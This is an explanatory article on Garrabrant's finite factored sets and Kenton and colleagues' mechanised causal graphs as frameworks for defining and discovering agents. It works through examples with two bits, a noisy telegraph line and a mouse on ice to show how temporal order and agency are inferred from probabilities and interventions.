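# Finite factored sets and mechanised causal graphs as ways to define and discover agents

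## Variables, interventions and the problem of locating an agent

Finite factored sets and mechanised causal graphs are two mathematical frameworks for describing how the parts of a situation depend on one another. Both bear on the theory of agency, which asks what makes a system an agent (roughly, something that picks its actions for the sake of their results) and how to establish that a given system is one. In an economics textbook, the author stipulates that the firm and the consumer are the agents. Outside textbooks, it is less clear which systems are agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that people behave as near-perfect agents in some settings and serve as other people's tools in others. Engineers also build learning systems from components that have no goals of their own, yet the whole system can become goal-directed.

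Both frameworks respond to the theory of causal models that the computer scientist Judea Pearl did most to develop, and they are hard to understand without it.

### Variables and independence

The outcome set is the set of all distinct ways things could turn out. For one roll of a die, it has six members. Asking whether the number is even sorts them into two groups, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. Such a division into non-overlapping parts is called a partition, and parity is the variable whose two values are these parts. Asking whether the number is 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6 gives another variable, called the band here, with three parts. Any partition of the outcome set defines a variable, and a six-member set has 203 partitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) treats a variable as a function that gives each possible world a value, which is equivalent because the worlds that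 share a value make up one part.

Some variables are functions of others. For example, the number rolled on a six-sided die determines its parity, but three numbers share each parity. Coarse-graining, which replaces detailed variables with fewer variables that are functions of them, causes more problems than one might expect.

Two variables are statistically independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. Equivalently, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) for every value A of the first variable and B of the second. With a fair die, parity and band are independent. For example, the only even number in the band 1–2 is 2, which has probability 1/6, and P(even) × P(1–2) is also 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The other five combinations work out the same way. Parity and "four or more" are dependent, because the even numbers that are four or more are 4 and 6, with a total probability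 of 1/3 rather than the 1/4 that independence requires. Independence depends on the probabilities as well as the partitions. If the die is loaded so that 6 comes up half the time and each other number one time in ten, parity and band become dependent, because P(even) is 0.7 and P(5–6) is 0.6, but the probability of both is 0.5 instead of 0.42.

### Causal graphs and interventions

Independence between variables is symmetric, and so is dependence. A barometer reading and the weather carry information about each other, but the probabilities alone are not enough to determine which one causes the other. A causal graph adds this direction by representing each variable as a node and drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the standard theory, the arrows never form a cycle.

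A structural causal model is a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and independent noise, which stands for whatever the modeller left out. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill, modelled without noise. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected and zero otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and the meat cooks according to the flame if it is on the grill. The equations specify how each variable depends on its causes, which the arrows in a causal graph don't show. Which causes count as direct depends on the chosen variables, because adding a variable between a cause and its effect can turn one arrow into two.

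To intervene on a variable is to set it by force, overriding its usual causes and leaving every other equation unchanged. Suppose someone pours kerosene on the grill, lights it, and keeps the flame low. The equation "flame = low" then replaces the old equation for the flame. The meat comes out rare even with the knob on high, and the gas level doesn't change, because the effects of an intervention run only forward along the arrows. Pearl writes this intervention as do(flame = low).

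Observing a value differs from setting it, as another of the encyclopedia's examples shows. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on one day in five. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and, independently, gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on migraines, but someone who sees Cheryl eating one should expect a migraine with probability of about 0.65, because roughly 69% of her banana days are deficiency days. If someone makes Cheryl eat a banana, the probability of a migraine is 0.26, the same as when nothing is known about what she ate. In the extreme case, a hidden coin lands heads with probability p, and two variables X and Y both copy it. Observing that X is heads makes Y certain to be heads, whereas setting X to heads leaves the probability that Y is heads at p. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models*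 (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that these two probabilities differ.

The graph also constrains which variables can be dependent, and d-separation is the rule for reading those constraints off it. Two variables are independent, given what is already known, if every path between them is closed. A path can follow arrows in either direction. It is closed if it passes through a variable whose value is known, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head there. Where arrows do meet head to head, at a common effect, the path is closed if neither that variable nor anything downstream of it is known, and learning one of them can open it. In Cheryl's case, the only path from banana to migraine runs through the deficiency, so for anyone who already knows about the deficiency, the banana is no further evidence about the migraine. In the grill example, the flame is a common effect of the igniter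 and the gas level. Those two are unrelated, but a cook who knows that gas is flowing and sees no flame can conclude that nobody pressed the igniter.

Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is closed. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) restates Pearl's result that d-separated variables are independent, given what is known, in every probability distribution compatible with the graph. If two variables are not d-separated, they are dependent in at least one compatible distribution, though not necessarily in all.

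### Who put the agent in the diagram?

Researchers represent choice with influence diagrams, which *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) traces to Howard and Matheson in 1984 and to Koller and Milch in 2003. An influence diagram is a graph with three kinds of node. Chance nodes, usually circles, are ordinary variables. Decision nodes, usually squares, stand for choices, and utility nodes, usually diamonds, stand for what the agent wants more of. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, shows what the agent knows when choosing. A decision node has no equation until the agent supplies one by adopting a policy, a rule that sets the probability of each action based on what the agent knows. The agent aims for a policy that maximises the expected sum of the utilities. The arrows in an influence diagram need not be causal. *Agent Incentives*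 (2021) adds the assumption that they follow the causal structure of the environment, and calls the result a "causal influence diagram".

One example there is a website that shows a user either political or apolitical posts. The choice of posts is the decision, the user's opinion is a chance node that the posts affect, and the number of clicks, which depends on both, is the utility. Once the website's policy is fixed, the diagram turns back into an ordinary structural causal model, and the choice of posts becomes one more variable with an equation. Nothing in the equations of the running system therefore identifies the posts as a choice or the clicks as a goal, and the modeller has to add those labels. Another modeller could have drawn an equally well-formed diagram with the user as the decision-maker and the click as the decision.

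The 2019 paper draws the contrast in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms. A causal graph can express the physical stance, which explains a thing by its mechanism, and an influence diagram can express the intentional stance, which explains it by goals. But the modeller chooses the stance, and where to apply it, before drawing the diagram. Kenton and colleagues object that modellers often assume the causal model without much justification, and that their mistakes then carry over into any safety analysis based on it.

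### Agents inside their own world

A modeller who knows which system is the agent may still be unable to draw a clear boundary around it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why in *Embedded Agency* by comparing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses buttons, and he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels that does not include him. Emmy lives within the environment she is trying to change, which makes her an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant say that such an agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as its environment. They warn that these four properties are connected. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent has room for copies, models or predictions of it, and once it contains them, the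 agent's output no longer passes through a single channel.

Their example of a prediction is a job interview. The applicant wants to be a security guard, and the interviewer wants someone who would not steal even with a good chance of getting away with it. The interviewer is either a superb judge of character or able to read the applicant's source code. The applicant's readiness to steal therefore affects the world both through any theft that takes place and, earlier, through the interviewer's prediction. Experimenting does not reliably reveal the effect on the prediction. An applicant who occasionally steals at random may find that stealing is beneficial, because the interviewer cannot foresee a random theft or may dismiss it as an anomaly, even though an applicant with a settled policy of stealing would not get the job.

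An intervention misses the second route for the same reason, since forcing the theft to happen does not change the interviewer's earlier opinion. Demski and Garrabrant trace the difficulty to how people pose decision problems. To ask how a different agent would do in the same situation, you must already have divided the universe into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent was, and they think most of the difficulty lies in making that division.

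### Two starting points

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) that Pearl's method of inferring causes from statistics depends heavily on a list of variables that somebody has drawn up beforehand, and that list may be wrong. Garrabrant starts with only a finite set of outcomes and their probabilities, and counts every partition of that set as a variable. A factored set is a set of outcomes together with some of its partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor picks out exactly one outcome. Parity and band factor the die in this way ("even" and "3–4" leave only the 4), and a six-member set has 61 factorisations in all. A variable's history is the set of factors needed to compute it, and two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factor.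 Garrabrant uses histories and orthogonality to infer which variables come before others.

Garrabrant had agents in mind from the start when he developed finite factored sets. In the interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he told Filan that the main fault of Pearl's framework was that it handled abstraction poorly. When one agent simulates another, the modeller wants some variables to be abstract copies of others, which Pearl's graphs do not represent well. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) later recast the theory with variables as functions on the outcome set, and extended the d-separation theorem to variables that are functions of one another. The 2021 paper does not define an agent, and its proposals about embedded agency come in a closing section that Garrabrant describes as much more speculative than the rest.

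*Discovering Agents* (August 2022), by Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and four co-authors, most of them at DeepMind, presents a method for discovering agents from experiments. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. The method uses mechanised causal graphs, a variant of the mechanised causal games of Lewis Hammond and colleagues. In these graphs, each ordinary variable has a mechanism variable, which fixes how it depends on its direct causes. The modeller has to supply the ordinary variables, a procedure for measuring and setting each one, and the results of experiments that intervene on both kinds of variable. The algorithm then produces an influence diagram, possibly with several agents, and marks the decisions and utilities in it. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions, one of which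 is that agents always choose optimally. Their summary for DeepMind's website, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), presents the method as extra assurance against modelling mistakes.

Kenton and colleagues say that their definition of agents closely matches an earlier one by Garrabrant, who described agents as ways for the future to influence the past through the agent's model of the future.

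Each approach can be judged partly by how it handles coarse-grained variables and embedded agents, whose world may contain a forecast of their own choice. A coarse-grained variable is a function of more detailed ones, as the temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles, or parity is a function of the number rolled on a die. Garrabrant and colleagues show that when such variables are included, there is generally no causal graph whose d-separations match the independences exactly. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables so that no value of one excludes a value of another, which rules out using the number and its parity together. They concede that the level of detail may affect whether their method finds an agent at all.

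Kenton and colleagues describe an experiment for detecting an agent in a trained system, which someone could run "in principle and under some assumptions", most easily in software. Garrabrant and colleagues mention an interest in neural networks but don't develop it. A trained network consists of many numbers, with no list of variables and no label on the part, if there is one, that makes choices.

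## Two bits: how a factored set derives an order in time

Two bits are enough to show how Garrabrant's method works. They have four possible outcomes: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A set of two or three outcomes has only one factorization, so four is the smallest number that allows more than one.

Four outcomes allow 15 partitions and therefore 15 variables, of which three matter here. The first bit separates {00, 01} from {10, 11}, and the second bit separates {00, 10} from {01, 11}. The third variable, Equal, records whether the two bits are equal, so it separates {00, 11} from {01, 10}. The bits seem basic, and Equal seems computed from them, only because of the labels. Each variable splits the outcomes in half, and any two determine the third. For example, if the second bit is 1 and the bits are unequal, the first bit must be 0.

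### Four ways to factor four outcomes

In a factorization, choosing one part from each factor picks out exactly one outcome, so the numbers of parts must multiply to the number of outcomes. Partitions with a single part don't count as factors, so four outcomes allow either one factor with four parts or a pair of factors with two parts each. An uneven partition such as {00} against {01, 10, 11} cannot belong to a pair, because 00 would have to lie in both parts of its partner. The remaining two-part partitions are the first bit, the second bit and Equal, and any two of them form a factorization. All three together don't, because "first bit 0, second bit 0, unequal" picks out no outcome. Garrabrant therefore lists four factorizations: the single four-part factor and the three pairs.

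Each factorization gives every variable a history, the smallest set of factors that suffices to compute it. "Smallest" means that every sufficient set includes the history. Such a set exists because the factors common to any two sufficient sets also suffice. To see why, suppose that sets C and D each suffice to compute a variable, and that two outcomes s and t agree on the factors common to C and D. Because the outcomes form a product, there is an outcome u that agrees with s on every factor in C and with t on all other factors. Since s and t agree on the common factors, u agrees with t on all of D. The variable has the same value at s and u because C suffices, and at u and t because D suffices. It therefore has the same value at s and t, so the common factors suffice. Garrabrant calls the function that builds u from s and t a chimera function.

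Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. One variable comes before another in structural time if the other's history includes all of its own, and strictly before if the other's history also has a factor that its own lacks. For the two bits this gives:

| Factors | History of the first bit | History of the second bit | History of Equal | Strict order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
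| One four-part factor | that factor | that factor | that factor | none |
| First bit, second bit | first bit | second bit | both factors | each bit before Equal |
| First bit, Equal | first bit | both factors | Equal | first bit and Equal before second bit |
| Second bit, Equal | both factors | second bit | Equal | second bit and Equal before first bit |

Garrabrant told Filan that he thinks of the factors mostly as independent sources of randomness. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if we learn the values of these sources one at a time, in any order, we know a variable no later than any variable it comes before.

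The definition agrees with clock time in at least one familiar case. Garrabrant's talk slides, *Finite Factored Sets*, apply it to the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The factors are the cells' starting states. After t steps, a cell's history is the square of starting cells within t rows and t columns of it. So one cell state comes strictly before another exactly when it belongs to an earlier step and is close enough to influence the other in the steps between.

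### From observations to an order

In the table, the factors are already chosen. For inference, Garrabrant instead starts with an observer who knows how often each outcome occurs. The observer notes which variables are independent and asks which order holds in every factored set consistent with those facts. Garrabrant collects the facts in an "orthogonality database", which has one list of variables that are orthogonal and another of variables that are not.

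The factored set need not have the same outcomes as the observer's list. A model, in Garrabrant's sense, is a factored set and a function that assigns an observed outcome to each of the set's own outcomes. Several hidden outcomes may lead to the same observed one. To see why this is necessary, suppose one coin sets the first bit. A second coin sets the second bit if the first bit is 0, and a third coin sets it if the first bit is 1. Three coins have eight outcomes, two for each observed pair of bits. If the coins have different biases, usually no two of the variables in the table are independent, so none of the pairs of factors can reproduce the frequencies. The single four-part factor can reproduce them, but it can also reproduce any other frequencies.

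Garrabrant and colleagues use the same construction to translate any causal graph into a factored space. They give each variable a separate factor for every combination of values of its direct causes. One variable in the graph then comes strictly before another in structural time exactly when a chain of arrows leads from it to the other. The three coins correspond to a graph with one arrow, from the first bit to the second.

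An inferred order has to hold in all models, including those with hidden structure that nobody has thought of. In Garrabrant's Example 1, a database of only two entries is enough to infer such an order. The first entry is that the first bit is orthogonal to Equal, and the second is that Equal is not orthogonal to itself. A variable is orthogonal to itself only if its history is empty, which happens only if it never varies, so the second entry means only that the bits are sometimes equal and sometimes not. For any model of this database, H(first), H(second) and H(equal) denote the three histories.

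1. H(first) and H(equal) have no factor in common, and H(equal) is not empty. These are the two entries in the database.
2. The second bit and Equal together determine the first bit. Any factors that suffice for both of them therefore suffice for the first bit, so every factor in H(first) is in H(second) or H(equal).
3. No factor in H(first) is in H(equal), so all of H(first) is in H(second).
4. The two bits together determine Equal, so every factor in H(equal) is in H(first) or H(second). None is in H(first), so all of H(equal) is in H(second).
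5. H(equal) has at least one factor. That factor is in H(second) and not in H(first), so H(second) is strictly larger than H(first), and the first bit comes strictly before the second.

The steps don't use the number of factors in the model or the number of hidden outcomes behind each observed one. The proof in the 2021 paper has an intersection sign at step 2 where it needs a union. The slides have the correct version.

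Such data could come from a noisy telegraph line. Suppose that 30% of the bits sent are 1s, and that the line flips a bit 20% of the time, whichever value it has. Let the first bit be the one sent and the second the one received. The outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 then have probabilities 0.56, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.24. The sent bit is 1 and the bits are equal with probability 0.24, which is 0.3 × 0.8, so the sent bit and Equal are independent. The other two pairs are dependent. The received bit is 1 with probability 0.38, so independence would require both bits to be 1 with probability 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.114, and the received bit to be 1 and equal to the sent bit with probability 0.38 × 0.8 = 0.304. Both events are the outcome 11, which has probability 0.24. If the observer reads the one independence as orthogonality, Example 1 applies, and the sent bit comes before the received bit.

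Applying Pearl's method to the two bits alone shows only that they are dependent. An arrow in either direction or a hidden common cause would explain that. In the slides, Garrabrant attributes this limitation to the list of variables. It omits Equal, so the method can't test whether the first bit is independent of Equal, which is the decisive question.

### What conditioning does to the factors

Learning a fact can make separate factors dependent. Suppose the factors are the first and second bits, and you learn that the bits are equal. Only 00 and 11 remain, so either factor alone suffices to compute both bits. But these two sufficient sets share no factors, and the empty set doesn't suffice, so there is no smallest sufficient set and the old definition of history no longer applies.

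Garrabrant fixes this with an extra condition. For any two remaining outcomes, combining one's values for the factors in the history with the other's values for the rest must give a remaining outcome. Combining the first bit of 00 with the second bit of 11 gives 01, which is no longer possible, so a history with only one factor fails the condition. Given that the bits are equal, each bit's history therefore contains both factors, and the bits are no longer orthogonal. Two variables are orthogonal given a third if, for each value of the third, their histories given that value share no factor.

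Likewise, the grill's igniter and gas level are unrelated until the cook knows whether there is a flame. Garrabrant replaces d-separation with conditional orthogonality, and the two agree for variables that come from a causal graph.

Garrabrant's Example 2 uses it to obtain an order among three bits. In the telegraph example, the receiving station would now pass its bit down another noisy line. In the database, the first bit is again orthogonal to Equal, which still compares the first two bits. The third bit is orthogonal to the first and to Equal given the second bit, but to neither without it. The last entry records that the second bit does not completely determine the third. Garrabrant proves that in every model the first bit comes strictly before the second, and the second strictly before the third.

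In the last step of that proof, learning the second bit ties factors together, as described above. The second bit's history is made up of the histories of the first bit and Equal, and learning the second bit ties all those factors into one block. Once the second bit is known, the third bit depends on nothing in the block. But the third bit is not orthogonal to the first, so it must depend on the block through the value of the second bit, which depends on every factor in the block. The third bit also depends on at least one factor outside the block, because it still varies after the second bit is known. With the three bits as the only variables, Pearl's method could not determine the direction, because the same independence is implied by a chain from first to third, a chain from third to first, and the second bit being a common cause of the other two.

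To show that the database is consistent, Garrabrant builds a model with 12 outcomes, although three bits have only eight combinations of values. Its three factors are the first bit, Equal, and a factor with three values, which sets the third bit to 0, sets it to 1, or copies the second bit to it.

### The fundamental theorem

The proofs above require orthogonality, but observers see probabilities. Garrabrant's fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects the two. A probability distribution factorizes over a factored set if the factors are independent under the distribution, so the probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities of its parts. The theorem is that two variables are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are independent given the third in every distribution that factorizes.

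In one direction this is unsurprising, because variables computed from separate independent sources are independent. For the converse, Garrabrant writes probabilities as polynomials. Suppose the factors are the two bits, which equal 1 with probabilities a and b. The bits are equal with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and the first bit is 1 while the bits are equal with probability ab. If the first bit and Equal were independent, ab would equal a × [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]. The difference between the two sides simplifies to

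a(1 − a)(2b − 1),

which is not zero for most values of a and b. The first bit and Equal are therefore not orthogonal in this factorization, as the table shows.

In the general case, suppose that two variables are independent in every distribution that factorizes. Then the corresponding difference is a polynomial that is zero for all positive values of its variables, so all its terms cancel and the equation between probabilities is an identity between polynomials. Polynomials break up into irreducible pieces in essentially one way, as whole numbers break up into primes. Garrabrant shows that each irreducible piece of the polynomial for the known fact corresponds to a block of factors that the fact ties together. Because of this identity, each piece divides either all the polynomials for the values of one variable or all those for the other. If a piece divides all of a variable's polynomials,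 that variable does not depend on the corresponding block, so no block can be in both histories.

Real data come from one distribution, whereas the theorem is about all of them. Garrabrant and colleagues narrowed this gap in 2024 by proving that independence throughout any small region of distributions is enough to establish orthogonality. Some small shift in the probabilities would therefore break an accidental independence. Garrabrant told Filan that, with a lot of data, it is reasonable to assume that variables that look independent are orthogonal, but we can't tell from a single set of frequencies whether their independence would survive such a shift.

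### Fair coins and other coincidences

The expression a(1 − a)(2b − 1) is zero when b is exactly one half. So if the second bit is a fair coin, the first bit is independent of Equal even though Equal depends on it. The bias of the first coin makes no difference. (Garrabrant and colleagues slip here. They make the first coin land one way 51% of the time and conclude that it is no longer independent of whether the coins differ. In fact, if the second coin stays fair, it is the second coin that loses its independence.)

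With two fair coins, each outcome has probability 1/4 and all three pairs of variables are independent. Suppose the observer treats all three independences as orthogonality. By Example 1, the first bit comes strictly before the second, because it is orthogonal to Equal. By the same argument with the bits swapped, the second comes strictly before the first. No model can satisfy both, so the database is inconsistent. Three of the four factorizations in the table fit the frequencies with two factors, and each puts a different variable last, so the frequencies don't determine an order.

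This failure reflects a general difference between orthogonality and independence. If a variable is orthogonal to each of two others, it is orthogonal to the pair, because the pair's history is the union of their two histories. Independence does not have this property. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a message that someone encrypts by combining it, bit by bit, with a random key. The message is independent of the key and of the ciphertext, but the two together determine it.

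The inference fails if the telegraph operator sends as many 1s as 0s. The outcomes then have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and Equal is independent of each bit. Treating this independence as orthogonality would imply that Equal never varies, which is false. No other method could recover the direction from these frequencies either, because exchanging sender and receiver leaves them unchanged.

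A less tidy coincidence can produce a wrong answer instead of a contradiction. Suppose that 38% of sent bits are 1s and that the line flips 3 in 31 of the 0s and 7 in 19 of the 1s. The probabilities of 00, 01, 10 and 11 are then 0.56, 0.06, 0.14 and 0.24. Now the received bit is independent of Equal and the other pairs are dependent, so an observer would wrongly conclude that the received bit came before the sent bit. The observer could not detect this mistake from the frequencies. However, the mistake occurs only if the error rates match the mix of 0s and 1s exactly. If they are slightly off, the received bit and Equal are dependent and the observer infers no order from them, although it might take a great deal of data to detect the dependence.

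Garrabrant answers the problem of coincidences by saying that the theory is about probabilities "in general position", without special relations among them, and that Pearl's theory needs the same assumption. The assumption is reasonable for biased coins and error rates, but less so for a reasoner who assigns one half to each of two possibilities because they have no reason to prefer either. Filan observed that a computer can output only countably many numbers, so the assumption might exclude every probability a computer could assign. Garrabrant hoped to apply the theory to the probabilities that an algorithm assigns to mathematical statements, and the 2021 paper names the uniform distribution on four outcomes as a major obstacle, since it would probably occur there often. In the interview he suggested equipping a factored set with symmetries, such as exchanging one bit with another, so that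 equal probabilities would be part of the structure, but he did not expect the fundamental theorem to hold in the same form.

Garrabrant thinks some order might be recoverable even when no variables are independent. A factored set with n two-part factors has only n adjustable probabilities. If there are more than n + 1 observed outcomes, it can produce only some of the possible distributions on them, and which ones it can produce is a clue to the order. The 2021 paper doesn't turn this into a method.

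### Is it time?

The order can also be read as a ranking of concepts. Garrabrant adapts an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. It is "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Someone could describe every symbol by its number and whether it is grue, without mentioning colour. Colour seems obviously better as a concept, but it is hard to explain why, because each scheme can define the other's terms.

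The outcomes here are the same as those of the two bits, with new names, and their frequencies can settle whether colour or grueness comes first. Suppose that 60% of the symbols are 0s, 70% are blue, and number and colour are independent. Then 46% are grue, and a symbol is both 0 and grue with probability 0.18. If number and grueness were independent, that probability would be 0.276, so they are dependent. By the argument of Example 1, number and colour both come before grueness, and Garrabrant thinks this is part of what makes them better concepts. He suggested to Filan that the individual neurons of a neural network might be grue-like variables, derived from more basic ones that nobody has identified.

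It is less clear whether this order should be called time. A reader of Garrabrant's work raised a case in which Bob tells Alice part of what he knows. If Bob has seen both bits and later tells Alice the first, the history of what Alice knows contains one factor and the history of what Bob knows contains two. Alice's knowledge therefore comes before Bob's in structural time, although she got it from him. The reader asked what a scientist could conclude from this ordering. Garrabrant replied, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign."

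Garrabrant did offer some consequences of the definition. Reasoners are more likely to know the earlier variable without the later one than the reverse. Anything orthogonal to the later variable, and so useless for learning about it, is also orthogonal to the earlier one. This second property is equivalent to the definition of structural time, and the 2021 paper presents it as a natural way to understand time in general. Garrabrant also pointed to the Game of Life, to the agreement with causal graphs, and to how an agent gathers information as time passes, so that "later" tends to mean "more information". He said that disagreements such as the one about Alice were partly why he speaks of time rather than causality. In his view, a variable is only the information it carries, so it makes no difference when or where Alice's brain stored the bit.

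Even in the Game of Life, the derived order only partly matches clock time. It matches for single cells, but Garrabrant conceded that the whole grid's state has the full history at every step, so all those states are simultaneous in the derived order. He also acknowledged that a large Game of Life computation has an enormous number of other factorizations, each giving its own order in time.

Another of his examples is a machine with two cells. At each step the first cell stays the same and the second changes to record whether the two differed. If the cells start out independent, with probabilities in general position, they are dependent after one step, which singles out the start. But after two steps the second cell is back at its original value. Its history contains one factor at the start, two after one step, and one again after two, so in structural time the second cell's state at step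 two comes before its state at step one. Structural time orders variables by the factors that go into them. This order matches clock time when the factors are starting conditions and no later step undoes the mixing.

### More outcomes, and infinitely many

The number of factorizations grows quickly but unevenly with the number of outcomes. Six outcomes have 61 factorizations. The outcomes can be arranged in a grid of two rows and three columns in 720 ways, but the 12 ways of reordering the rows and columns leave the two factors unchanged, so there are 60 two-factor factorizations. The other one has a single factor with six parts. A prime number of outcomes has only the single-factor factorization. Three bits, with eight outcomes, have 1,681 factorizations, and four bits, with sixteen, have 181,880,899,201. Garrabrant was surprised to find that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences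 did not list these counts, and added them in April 2021.

Checking the factorizations of the observed outcomes is not enough to infer an order, because a model may have any number of hidden outcomes. The 2021 paper leaves open whether the problem is decidable, meaning whether an algorithm can always determine in finite time if a given order follows from a given database. A search through ever larger models can show that an order does not follow by finding a counterexample, but it can never confirm that one does. A bound on the size of the models that need checking would solve the problem, but Garrabrant had none. A search through proofs like that of Example 1 could confirm some orders, and he told Filan that such a program should at least be able to find good new examples. The 2024 recasting focuses on independence and does not address decidability.

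More is known about infinite sets, which the 2021 paper excludes. In the set of all infinite strings of bits, with each bit as a factor, the question "does the string contain finitely many 1s?" has no history. The bits from the hundredth onwards suffice to answer it, and so do those from the millionth onwards. No bit belongs to all of these sufficient sets, so there is no smallest one. The fundamental theorem fails too. The questions "are all the bits 0?" and "are all the bits 1?" are independent in every distribution that factorizes, because at least one of these events has probability zero when the bits are independent. But each question depends on every bit, so Garrabrant does not want to call them orthogonal.

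He conjectured that the theorem would hold on infinite sets with finitely many factors, and later work supports this. *Countably Factored Spaces* reports that Filan extended all the results, including the theorem, to countable sets with finitely many factors. *The fundamental theorem for measurable factor spaces* covers all measurable spaces, the general setting of probability theory, again with finitely many factors.

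Infinitely many factors are harder to handle. *Countably Factored Spaces* allows a countable infinity of them by admitting only well-behaved partitions. For an infinite string of bits, the only yes-or-no questions it admits are those that a finite number of bits can settle, which excludes both of the troublesome examples. Histories then exist, and orthogonal variables are independent, but the post leaves the converse unproved. The post on measurable spaces adds that, with infinitely many factors, an event that has probability zero in one distribution may have positive probability in another, so there is no common standard for which events to ignore when defining a history. Admitting only variables with finite histories would avoid this problem, but it would rule out continuous time, one of Garrabrant's main reasons for wanting infinite factored sets.

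## A mouse on ice: how a mechanised causal graph identifies an agent

Kenton and colleagues explain their method with a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and moves left or right on an icy floor. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose; otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. Three variables describe each run: the move D, the final position X, and U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The move affects the position, and the position affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, so the causal graph is D → X → U.

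A mouse that moves right can land on the right and find the cheese there, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or slip to the left and find it there, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Its total chance of getting the cheese is 0.7. Moving left gives a chance of 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. Because U is either 1 or 0, these chances are also the expected utilities, so a mouse that wants cheese should move right. If someone changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, the two expected utilities swap and the mouse should move left.

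In general, the chance of cheese is higher for moving right than for moving left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is negative when left is better. Some examples:

| p | q | Chance of cheese, moving right | Chance of cheese, moving left | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
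| 0.5 | any | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| any | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |

When p is 0.25, the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way, so the mouse should head away from the cheese. Lowering p only from 0.75 to 0.6 also makes the ice more slippery, but moving right is still best. In a summary on the Alignment Forum website, Kenton and colleagues write that the mouse will adapt if it knows the ice has become more slippery, but with these numbers that is true only if p falls below one half.

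### Rules as variables

In an ordinary structural causal model of the mouse, p and q are numbers in the equations for X and U. Kenton and colleagues turn them into variables. Their mechanised structural causal model contains the object-level variables D, X and U, which describe a single run, and exactly one mechanism variable governing each of them. The mechanism of X is the slip rule, given by p, and the mechanism of U is the cheese rule, given by q. The mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule, which here is just a probability of moving right, because the mouse observes nothing before it moves.

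Some arrows in such a model connect object-level variables, and others lead from a mechanism to the variable it governs. There can also be arrows between mechanisms, although causal modellers usually assume there are none. This is reasonable for physical laws. Air temperature, for example, depends on altitude in the same way in every country, however much high ground the country has. But a decision rule can depend on other mechanisms. If q drops from 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse learns of it, the mouse's rule changes from "right" to "left", so the cheese rule has an arrow to the decision rule. The slip rule has one too, because the best move also changes when p drops from 0.75 to 0.25.

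These two arrows point against the order of events in a run, in which the mouse moves first and gets the cheese last. Kenton and colleagues think this matches Garrabrant's idea that agents let the future influence the past. The mouse learned about the ice and the cheese on earlier occasions, so no influence literally travels back in time.

Arrows between mechanisms can form a cycle, unlike object-level arrows. If two players each adapt to the other's strategy, their decision rules have arrows in both directions. Equations that form a cycle can have one solution, several or none, just as a game can have one equilibrium, several or none. Kenton and colleagues assume that there is exactly one solution.

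### Changes the mouse can learn about

If an experimenter changes q but the mouse has no way to find out, its decision rule will stay the same even if it wants nothing but cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore suggest imagining many runs. Someone places the mouse in the three squares again and again, and the mouse can adjust its decision rule only on the basis of earlier runs. Intervening on the cheese rule means changing q in every run. The experimenter then waits until the mouse's behaviour has settled, and estimates its decision rule from a large number of further runs. (For complete precision, the number would have to be infinite.)

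Intervening on an object-level variable means changing a single run after the mouse's behaviour has settled, for example by pushing the mouse into the left square. The push changes X and the chance of cheese in that run. It doesn't change the mouse's move, because the mouse had no earlier run in which to learn about the push.

The same distinction matters in games. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes interventions that players know about when they choose their policies from interventions made afterwards. In its example, a worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, and a firm sees only whether the worker went to university. A job is worth 5 to the worker. University costs a hard-working worker 1 and a lazy one 2. In one equilibrium, no worker goes to university, and the firm would reject anyone who did. If someone then sends all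 workers to university and the firm doesn't know about this intervention, the workers get no job and lose 1.5 on average. If instead the firm learns, before choosing a hiring rule, that a lottery will send half of all workers to university, a degree carries no information about temperament. The firm then does best to hire everyone, and workers gain 4.25 on average.

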